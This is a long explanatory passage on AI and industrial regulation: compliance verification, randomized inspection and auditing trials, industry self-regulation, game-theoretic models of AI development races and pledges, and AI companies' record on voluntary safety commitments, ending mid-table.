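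*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If each detected 10 per cent of breaches, all six would detect about 47 per cent between them. This calculation fails if one deception can defeat several checks at once. Much of the technology also has yet to be built or tested against people trying to beat it.

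Hiding a training run may also get easier. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a result that takes 25,000 chips today would take about 400. The estimate is rough and the trend may not last, but a regulator cannot assume that training a dangerous system will always require a very large building.

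Whether developers have a lawful alternative depends on what the rule demands. A company that must test a model before release can still train it, and can sell it if it passes. If large training runs are banned, the company loses the model's entire value, so it has a much stronger reason to hide the work or move it abroad. But a lawful alternative helps only if it does less harm. Licensing H200 chip sales to China may reduce smuggling, but the chips still reach China, which the controls were meant to prevent.

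### Does evasion mean a rule should go?

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI rules based on risk categories will often move or conceal harm, because companies will redesign their systems to fit the categories. He offers no data, though Volkswagen's cars are an example of this. He recommends monitoring a rule's effects and continuing to revise it. The responses to the diesel fraud and the return of CFC-11 both relied on better monitoring.

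Evasion does not prove that a rule should be dropped. In the invented example, 70 per cent of firms evade the strict rule, yet harm still falls by 27 per cent. A rule should be dropped if an alternative would work better, as the mild rule would in that example. Dropping the ban on CFC-11 would have been a mistake, because even with the illegal production, the world was emitting far less of the gas than in the 1980s.

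The share of firms that comply can also overstate how much a rule reduces risk, because the least careful firms may be the most likely to evade it. Suppose nine careful firms each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a tenth, careless firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the nine obey a rule that eliminates their risk and the tenth evades it, compliance is 90 per cent but the total risk falls by only about 8 per cent.

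A better reason to relax a rule is that enforcing it costs more than it is worth. Heyes describes a study of American oil spills by Mark Cohen, who put the cost of preventing one more gallon from spilling at $5.50. Industry would spend $3.98 on precautions and the Coast Guard would spend $1.52 on patrols. Suppose a spilled gallon did $5 of harm. Preventing it would be worthwhile if firms took the precautions unprompted, but not if the government had to pay for patrols.

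Companies also keep secrets where the rules are light. Boeing did not have to disclose its bad simulator test, and OceanGate avoided having the Titan certified. Companies have reasons to hide bad news from customers, investors and courts as well as regulators, and many of those reasons would remain if the rules were relaxed.

Strict penalties can nevertheless make secrecy worse when regulators rely on firms to report their own problems. Livernois and McKenna, whom Heyes cites, showed that higher fines for pollution can increase it by discouraging honest reports. One remedy is to punish concealment more heavily than the original fault, but whether this works depends on the chance of discovery. If a company pays $10 million for a fault it reports and $100 million for one it is caught hiding, a 20 per cent chance of discovery makes the average cost of hiding $20 million, so the company does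 better to report. If the chance is only 5 per cent, hiding costs $5 million on average, and the company has a reason to keep quiet.

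## Do inspectors, auditors and industry peers make firms safer?

A regulator that cannot rely on firms to report their own faults needs someone else to look for them. It might send a government inspector, rely on an auditor hired by the firm, or leave the job to engineers from rival companies. Disaster inquiries cannot show which of these works best, because they examine only firms where something went wrong. Researchers have learned more from cases where firms were selected for checks at random.

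### Government inspectors

The effect of a safety inspection is hard to measure. Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident, so the workplaces they visit tend to have worse records than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, which can make an inspection look effective even if it changed nothing.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a fairer comparison possible. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industries and parts of the state. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The study used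 insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

They found no sign that inspections damaged the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. Their best estimate was that inspections raised employment by 2.7 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent. The estimate for sales was much less precise, ranging from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent. A large loss of jobs therefore looks unlikely, but the study cannot rule out a noticeable loss of sales.

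The study was also not quite a randomised trial, because the agency picked the inspected firms by lottery but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw and had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence "moderate" in its review, but noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

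Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress about the study, estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. About $33,000 of that was lower insurance claims. The rest was based on a survey in which executives guessed that each dollar of claims came with another $2 to $5 in disruption costs. If firms could save that much, it would be odd that they needed an inspector to make them do it. Some managers may not have known what was wrong until inspectors, who give advice as well as fines, told them.

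A larger study by the same researchers used a federal lottery that selected workplaces for inspection, and this time they knew which workplaces had not been selected. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, describes 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates. Being selected reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over about four years, or by 4 per cent at the workplaces that were inspected. There was a 7 per cent chance of seeing a difference at least that large if inspections had no effect, so the foundation called the result highly suggestive rather than strong evidence.

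The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the reduction at 9 per cent over five years, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection, compared with 0.8 in the foundation's summary. Part of the gap probably arises because inspectors visited 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within three years anyway, and the lower estimate doesn't adjust for those visits. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent between $1,400 and $4,300 to prevent each serious injury. Even the higher figure looks like good value, although it excludes what employers spent on repairs.

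### Auditors whom the firm pays

Inspectors are scarce, so many governments let firms hire private auditors instead. The cladding manufacturers in the Grenfell case paid for their own tests, as do most companies that need a certificate. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this distorts the results.

Since 1996 a court order there has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, no auditor may keep a client for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to practise.

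But the factory chose and paid its auditor. It could shop around for a favorable report, so auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work. If both sides already knew what would be in the report, the auditor also had no reason to measure anything. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit that would have cost around $800 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and mostly filed them without acting on them.

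In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report what happened when they changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
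3. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20 per cent of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of soot and dust readings there as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it.

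| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with the engineers | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that engineers put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories in the reformed group. So the old system had given them a reason to lie, and the improvement did not come from better auditors volunteering for the reform.

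The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories reduced their emissions. For one common measure of organic waste in water, which averaged 191 milligrams per litre at factories without further treatment, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams. The legal limit is 30, so the average factory would still be far above the limit, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely high readings under the old system also affect the result. Capping them shrinks the average reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

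The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the money helped. The researchers think each change depended on the others. A higher fee without re-checking would give the auditor more to lose by annoying a client, and a randomly assigned auditor might still invent the numbers if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

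### Why more inspections did little in Gujarat

The same team also worked with Gujarat's regulator to test whether government inspectors would be effective if they visited more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which doubled the inspection rate at a random group of factories. According to J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, 481 of 960 factories got the extra visits. Each was guaranteed at least one inspection a year and could expect about three. The regulator could not choose which factories got the extra visits.

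Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers think this is because the regulator already knew roughly which factories polluted most. When it chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra random visits went mostly to factories that were not extreme polluters. The researchers estimate that visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

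A visit to an ordinary violator achieved so little because doubling the chance of detection does not deter a factory that expects no punishment. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), the researchers found that the regulator largely reserved costly punishments for extreme polluters.

One likely reason random inspections seem to have worked in California is that employers gain from preventing injuries, through benefits such as lower insurance costs and fewer lost working days. An inspector who points out a missing machine guard is partly helping the owner, so telling the owner about the problem may be enough. A dye works, by contrast, spends money on cleaning its waste water to help people downstream, so an inspector has to make it fear the consequences of polluting.

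Evidence from both the United States and Gujarat supports sending inspectors where they expect the most trouble. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the American agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. Letting officials decide whom to visit creates a risk that they will spare firms they ought to inspect. In Gujarat, this discretion did more good than harm, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. Random selection was more useful in the audit reform, because auditors could not know which readings the engineers would repeat.

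### A chemical industry code without penalties

Companies in the same trade often understand its dangers better than any official. They also suffer when one of them has an accident, because customers and politicians may blame the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that this shared risk gives firms a reason to regulate themselves together, but also gives each a reason to leave the work to the others.

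Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's main attempt at self-regulation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster, when the public thought badly of the industry. Members had to accept codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. For the first decade or so, they did not need an outside body to certify that they followed the codes, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

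A programme like this can look more effective than it is. Levine gave Congress the example of a government scheme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. If 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods and the methods do nothing, some firms will still have few injuries for a couple of years by chance and qualify. These members will then have better records than other firms, and better records than before they adopted the methods, although the scheme has prevented no injuries.

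King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members of Responsible Care were improving more slowly than the rest of the chemical industry. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the comparison covered 1,500 companies and accounted for plant size and products. The paper concluded that an industry has difficulty keeping self-regulation effective without explicit penalties, because some firms will join for the reputation and do little else.

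Firms with the most to hide may have had the most reason to join, so the programme could have helped them without making them look better than outsiders. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, dealt with this by using influences that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected its pollution in any other way. In their data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership appeared to raise toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate depends on the assumption that those influences affected pollution only through membership, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe economists as still sharply divided over voluntary programmes.

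The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* counted accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that membership cut them by roughly two-thirds. The pollution and accident results can both be right, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from a slow leak of solvent falls on other people. Companies therefore had much more reason to use neighbouring companies' advice about explosions than to act on the pollution code.

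The association later made independent certification compulsory, from 2005 according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. This was better than relying on members' own assurances. But the Gujarat auditors were also nominally independent, so much depends on who chooses the certifier.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It sends teams of experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade every plant. The chief executives learn how their plants compare, but the public does not see the grades.

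*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known account of the institute, by the sociologist Joseph Rees, judges it a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any reactor could put them all out of business. A nuclear company in 1979 could not be confident of surviving a competitor's disaster, as a chemical company might be, so it had a strong interest in finding the worst-run plant in the country and fixing it.

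Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the government regulator, attributes INPO's creation to the shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. But in 1979 an owner would have contributed at most $5 million per reactor, compared with $158 million today, so fear of losing the industry seems a better explanation. Devanney also points out that it would be nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without belonging to INPO, which makes membership effectively mandatory.

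| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Mostly the member itself | Operators from outside the plant |
| What a bad result cost | Very little | Embarrassment before other chief executives, and trouble with insurers |
| What one member's disaster could do to the rest | Damage their reputation | Close their plants |
| Government power behind it | Ordinary pollution and safety law | A regulator that licenses every reactor and can shut it |

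The last row may matter a great deal. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but little had changed. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. Criticism from peers had much more effect once the government's order was costing the company money.

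Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so its effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. But The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises that the government also wrote more rules and enforced them harder after the accident, and operators had gained experience by then as well. The decline therefore doesn't show that INPO deserves all the credit, or that it would have worked without the commission.

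The institute also had only a few dozen companies to oversee, all running similar machines. An industry of thousands of small firms would find it harder to shame its worst member, and might not know which firm that was. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a 1994 study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on somebody forcing the minority to comply.

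### Persuade first, punish later

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive regulation*, turned a similar idea into a general strategy, which they picture as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains what is wrong and asks the firm to fix it. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves up through warning letters, fines and prosecution, and at the top it can take away the firm's licence. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that the regulator should move back down once the firm cooperates.

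One reason to warn firms before prosecuting them is to save effort. Suppose 100 firms are breaking a rule and the regulator can bring 20 prosecutions a year. If it picks firms at random, each faces a 20 per cent chance of going to court. If it first writes to all 100 and 80 comply, it can prosecute all of the remaining 20. A firm that understands this has a good reason to comply when the letter arrives. The other reason is to keep firms' goodwill, since a company that was trying to obey may become less helpful if it is fined without warning.

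The strategy has a weakness at the bottom of the pyramid. If the first discovery of a violation brings only a polite request, a selfish firm can put off complying until it is caught. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each year, it can expect to save the cost of compliance for about ten years.

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls responsive regulation arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement. The evidence for it is less impressive. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the research, reports that more dialogue does not guarantee more compliance, and that firms that understand the rules poorly may see escalation as bullying. Braithwaite is more optimistic, and his website lists several supporting studies, including a 2016 review of what deters corporate crime.

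None of the trials above compared persuading first with punishing first, so they cannot show which works better, but they do suggest what a persuade-first strategy needs in order to work. Responsible Care had only the first level of the pyramid, and its record on pollution was poor. Gujarat's regulator used severe penalties, cutting off water or electricity to about a tenth of the audited factories in a single year. But it rarely used the middle levels, and ordinary violators had little to fear. It also could not escalate against a factory whose auditor reported no problems. INPO comes closest to the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite described, with private criticism at the bottom and the loss of a licence far above it.

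### From common injuries to rare catastrophes

All the trials measured harms that happen often. A similar trial of inspections at firms like the one in the reference case would be impractical because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose there were 10,000 such firms, half of them were inspected, and inspections halved the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect, the trial would have to run for about 90 years, during which there would be nearly 70 catastrophes and 70 million deaths.

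If we instead assume that the results for injuries carry over, a 9 per cent reduction in the reference firm's risk would be worth $90 million a year, far more than the $3,400 an inspection costs. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would cover that cost. But after a 9 per cent reduction, the firm would still impose $910 million a year in expected harm, so inspections might be well worth having and still leave most of the risk in place.

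The assumption itself is doubtful, because the precautions that prevent common injuries may do nothing to prevent rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that the company had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Handrails and hard hats had reduced those injuries, but they could not stop a tower from overflowing with petrol. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* similarly criticises inspectors who choose their targets by injury rate, because they miss firms whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm.

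Choosing which firms to inspect gets harder for the same reason. Gujarat's regulator could guess which factories polluted most and check by taking a sample, but a regulator can't take a sample to measure whether a firm's yearly risk of killing a million people is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

The lesson about auditors should carry over better, because auditors are tempted to please a paying client however often disasters happen. But re-checking works only for measurements that someone can repeat. A second engineer can repeat the test of a flight-control sensor at Boeing, or of an AI model before release, to see whether the first result was reported honestly, but cannot check an estimate of a catastrophe's probability this way.

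Even honest and expert checkers can miss a serious hazard. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, while both INPO and government inspectors visited the plant.

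## Can a model show how much AI regulation is too much?

Nobody can run a trial to see whether a rule prevents an AI catastrophe, and the AI industry is too young to have much of a safety record. Some researchers instead use game theory, which studies how people choose when each person's result depends on what others do. The Anh Han of Teesside University and several colleagues have used it to study when a rule against unsafe AI development would do more harm than good.

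### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race to dominate some field through AI. The simplest version has two developers.

1. Both must complete the same number of development steps. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and they split it if they tie.
2. Each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and goes at a speed of 1, while unsafe work is faster by a factor s.
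3. A winner that worked unsafely has a disaster with probability p and loses everything it gained.

The model counts gains per unit of time, so winning 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. Suppose s is 1.5, p is 0.6 and the prize is worth 100 at the safe speed. A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival can expect 100 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 60. (The prize is so large that the extra cost of safe work hardly matters.)

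| A developer's average gain | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Works safely | 50 | 0 |
| Works unsafely | 60 | 30 |

Each developer gets more by cutting corners, whatever the rival does, so both cut corners and get 30 each. If both had worked safely, they would have got 50 each.

In general, two safe developers share a prize worth 1, and two unsafe ones share s(1 − p) on average, so unsafe work is better for the pair if p is below 1 − 1/s.

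Han and colleagues predict what developers will choose by assuming that they copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try something else. Over time, this favours the choice that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Across those two cases, safe work scores a total of 1/2 + 0 and unsafe work scores s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, so safe work does better if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

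| Zone | p, if s = 1.5 | What developers choose | What is better for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Unsafe work | Safe work |
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | Safe work | Safe work |

Developers would accept a 70 per cent chance of losing everything because a developer that works safely gets nothing if its rival cuts corners. If it were sure that its rival would work safely, it would do the same, because at that risk working safely would earn it 50 and cutting corners only 45.

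These limits apply to a short race, in which the prize matters far more than what developers earn along the way. Han and colleagues find that in a long race, developers may be too careful, and society could gain if more of them took risks.

### Penalties and pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) considers what happens if a regulator punishes all unsafe work. In one example, the penalty reduces a developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so cutting corners becomes slower than working safely. This helps in the dilemma zone but does harm in the innovation zone, which the paper calls over-regulation. If p is 0.1 in the innovation zone, two unsafe developers would expect 67.5 each, but the penalty makes them work safely for 50 each, about a quarter less.

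A regulator that knew p and s could limit punishment for unsafe work to the dilemma zone, but it is unlikely to know them in time. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology's effects are hard to predict until many people use it, and by then the technology is hard to change.

Han and colleagues propose voluntary pledges as a way to avoid over-regulation. Before the race, each of two developers may offer to work safely. The pledge binds them only if both offer, and then either the rival or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks it. A developer that refuses to pledge can work as it likes without punishment.

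The scheme works because developers who are willing to pledge do not work safely if their rival refuses. A developer can therefore no longer refuse to pledge and expect to race against a slow, safe rival.

| | Both pledge and keep their word | One refuses, so both work unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 50 each | 30 each |
| p = 0.1 | 50 each | 67.5 each |

Developers sign when p is 0.6 and refuse when it is 0.1, and both choices give the pair the better result. The regulator does not have to estimate the risk, because developers acting in their own interest make the choice that suits their zone. In *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, Han, Santos and colleagues find that punishing all unsafe work reduces it in both the dilemma and innovation zones, while punishing only broken pledges reduces it mainly in the dilemma zone.

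The pledges need an effective penalty for breaking them, which the commitments AI companies have made generally lack. In the model, a developer that punishes a cheating rival also slows itself down. The scheme works well if the punisher loses 30% of its speed, but if it has to stop its own work entirely, some developers sign the pledge and then break it.

### Adding harm to outsiders

In these calculations, a disaster takes away the winner's prize and does no other damage. The 2019 paper reports that its results also hold when a setback spreads to other developers or to society. But neither of its two limits includes the size of the harm to outsiders, which matters most in a catastrophe.

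What follows is this reference's own extension of the model. Suppose a disaster also does harm to outsiders worth h times the prize.

1. Two safe developers still produce a prize worth 1.
2. Two unsafe developers gain s(1 − p) on average and do sph of harm to outsiders. The factor s appears in both because the harm, like the prize, arrives sooner.
3. Safe work is better for everyone together if 1 > s(1 − p) − sph.
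4. Dividing by s and rearranging gives p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

If s is 1.5 and h is 9, the lower limit falls from 0.33 to 0.033. (Counting the harm without the factor s would give 0.048.) The upper limit stays at 0.78, because developers do not bear the harm to outsiders and so make the same choices as before.

This changes the conclusion about punishing all unsafe work. If p is 0.1, two unsafe developers together gain 135, but outsiders lose 135 on average, so society gains nothing. Safe work would have produced 100, so a penalty that looked like over-regulation prevents a large loss.

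Voluntary pledges do not help at this level of risk because developers sign only if both prefer to be safe, and here both prefer not to be. Nobody can punish them for refusing to sign. When the risk is between 0.033 and 0.33, leaving uncommitted firms free lets them profit at outsiders' expense.

The reference case falls into the same gap. If the prize from unsafe work is its $2 billion a year, the $10 trillion harm is 5,000 times as large, and the lower limit is about 1 in 15,000. The firm's risk of 1 in 10,000 is above that limit. A safe version that went at two-thirds of the speed would produce $1.33 billion a year, which is more than the $1 billion left from unsafe work after subtracting $1 billion of expected harm.

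Outsiders may also gain from AI, which raises the limit again. If safe development, or unsafe development that succeeds, gave them benefits worth nine times the prize, the limit for h = 9 would rise from 0.033 to about 0.18. So a large possible harm does not by itself justify a strict rule.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first and most directly on developers and their immediate users. If most of the damage stopped there, h would be small and pledges would work better. But a company can lose no more than it has, so if the damage then spread to millions of other people, it would matter little that the company had suffered first.

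Liability could close part of the gap. If developers could pay damages equal to the prize, they would prefer a pledge whenever p was above about 0.17. Below that they would still refuse it, because they could not pay for the rest of the harm.

Testing before release could do more. Han and colleagues note in their paper on pledges that a vaccine maker needs approval before it can collect its prize, but an AI developer can usually release its product without it. Suppose a regulator tested AI products and blocked some of the unsafe ones, denying their developers the prize. If p were 0.1, the regulator would have to block about 75 per cent of unsafe products to make developers choose safe work. If developers could also make enforceable pledges, blocking about 26 per cent would be enough, because they would then both prefer to be safe.

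### Who has a reason to enforce the rules?

The race model assumes that someone will punish a breach. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) built a model in which regulators also act in their own interest. Regulators receive funding when people use AI, and enforcing the rules costs them money. In the basic version, a regulator that does nothing gets the same funding and avoids that cost, so regulators never enforce the rules, however severe the official penalty.

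Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch can help if the AI is not too risky for its users. But once developers comply, regulators have no one to catch and earn no rewards, so they stop enforcing the rules and unsafe work returns.

The researchers get a better result if users adopt AI only when its regulator has a good record, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. In their simulations, this worked when enforcement cost 0.5 and funding was worth 4, but failed when enforcement cost 5, more than the funding. The cost of enforcement matters for AI because testing the most capable systems takes expensive computers and scarce experts. Users' caution also does little for people who may be hurt by a product they never bought.

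Rewarding private regulators for catching offenders causes similar problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator. It compares "bounty" incentives, which the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe work, with "vigilant" incentives, which the government pays unless they miss unsafe work they should have caught.

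Suppose good checking costs the auditor 1, the government's payment is 2, and companies behave safely only if they expect good checking.

| Auditor's profit | Bounty | Vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|
| Checks well, so companies behave safely | −1 | 1 |
| Checks badly, so companies behave unsafely | 0 | 0, if the government discovers the failure |

Under the bounty, an auditor earns less if it is a good deterrent. Under the vigilant payment it earns more, but with these figures only if the government discovers more than half of the auditor's failures. Otherwise the auditor does better by checking badly. The Gujarat audit reform could pay auditors for accuracy because engineers repeated their readings, but an AI auditor's failure to notice a rare danger might stay hidden until the disaster.

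Bova and colleagues advise against making these payments too generous, because the extra caution can slow low-risk work. They make an exception where harm to outsiders is large, which fits the lower limit in the extension above.

### People playing the race

A recent experiment casts some doubt on these models' assumption that developers respond to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a version of the race in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

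With s at 1.5, the original limits put those three risks in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, so players should have been much more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The experiment's payoffs were not identical to the model's, so this result does not refute the limits, but it is some evidence against using them to predict behaviour.

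Players responded more clearly to each other. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe choice by the rival raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe work in the next round by about 80 per cent. The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to choose safe work more often after a safe round, but this result was only just significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first choices. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing.

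If real developers copy each other's shortcuts, a regulator might do more good by showing each developer that the others are working safely than by publishing new risk estimates. But unlike a volunteer in an online-style game, an AI company has engineers, lawyers and months to decide. The experiment also put only the players themselves at risk.

### What a regulator would still need to know

The zones are useful only to someone who can estimate the quantities that define them, and the zones' limits change greatly when those quantities change.

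| Speed of unsafe work (s) | Lower limit with no outside harm | Lower limit if h = 9 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.89 |

Suppose p is 0.05 and h is 9. A regulator should then require safe work if skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, but not if it triples the speed. Developers know better than the regulator how much time they would save, and they have a reason to exaggerate.

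The model also assumes that finishing sooner benefits society as much as it benefits the winner. But part of a developer's reward for speed may come from winning customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, and society gains little from that. If so, the innovation zone is smaller than the model suggests, even when outsiders face no danger.

AI development also does not have to produce a single winner. In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues point out that open and commercial AI models may coexist and serve different markets, which would weaken the pressure to finish first. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies in their model cannot move to a country with looser rules, although real companies can.

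Above all, developers in the race model have only two ways to work, and the safe way never causes a disaster. A real regulator has to decide whether a developer should test a system for a week, a month or a year, and some danger will remain whichever it chooses. Regulators can't use the model to make that choice until someone measures how much each extra month of testing reduces the risk.

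## How well have AI companies kept to their own safety rules?

The race model predicts that a developer will stop working safely if its rivals cut corners. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have been making public safety promises since 2023, so there is now a short record to test that prediction against.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous flaws, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies met their commitments.

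Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

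The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI got 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Apple 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because companies whose models don't make either passed automatically.

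A company that scored zero published no adequate evidence of keeping its promise, but it may still have kept it. Some companies, for example, may have had good security and good reasons not to describe it. The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Nor do the scores show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

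Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. This looks better than the record of Responsible Care, whose members did worse than other chemical companies on pollution. But the forum's six members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write safety reports, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly use models developed by others.

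### What a safety framework contains

Many developers have since published more detailed promises, usually called safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous capabilities that a model might develop, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company plans to have in place by the time a model reaches them. In principle, the company can then avoid expensive precautions for harmless models and does not have to invent safeguards in a hurry.

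Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The table simplifies three of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| If a model could | Anthropic plans to | Anthropic thinks all developers should |
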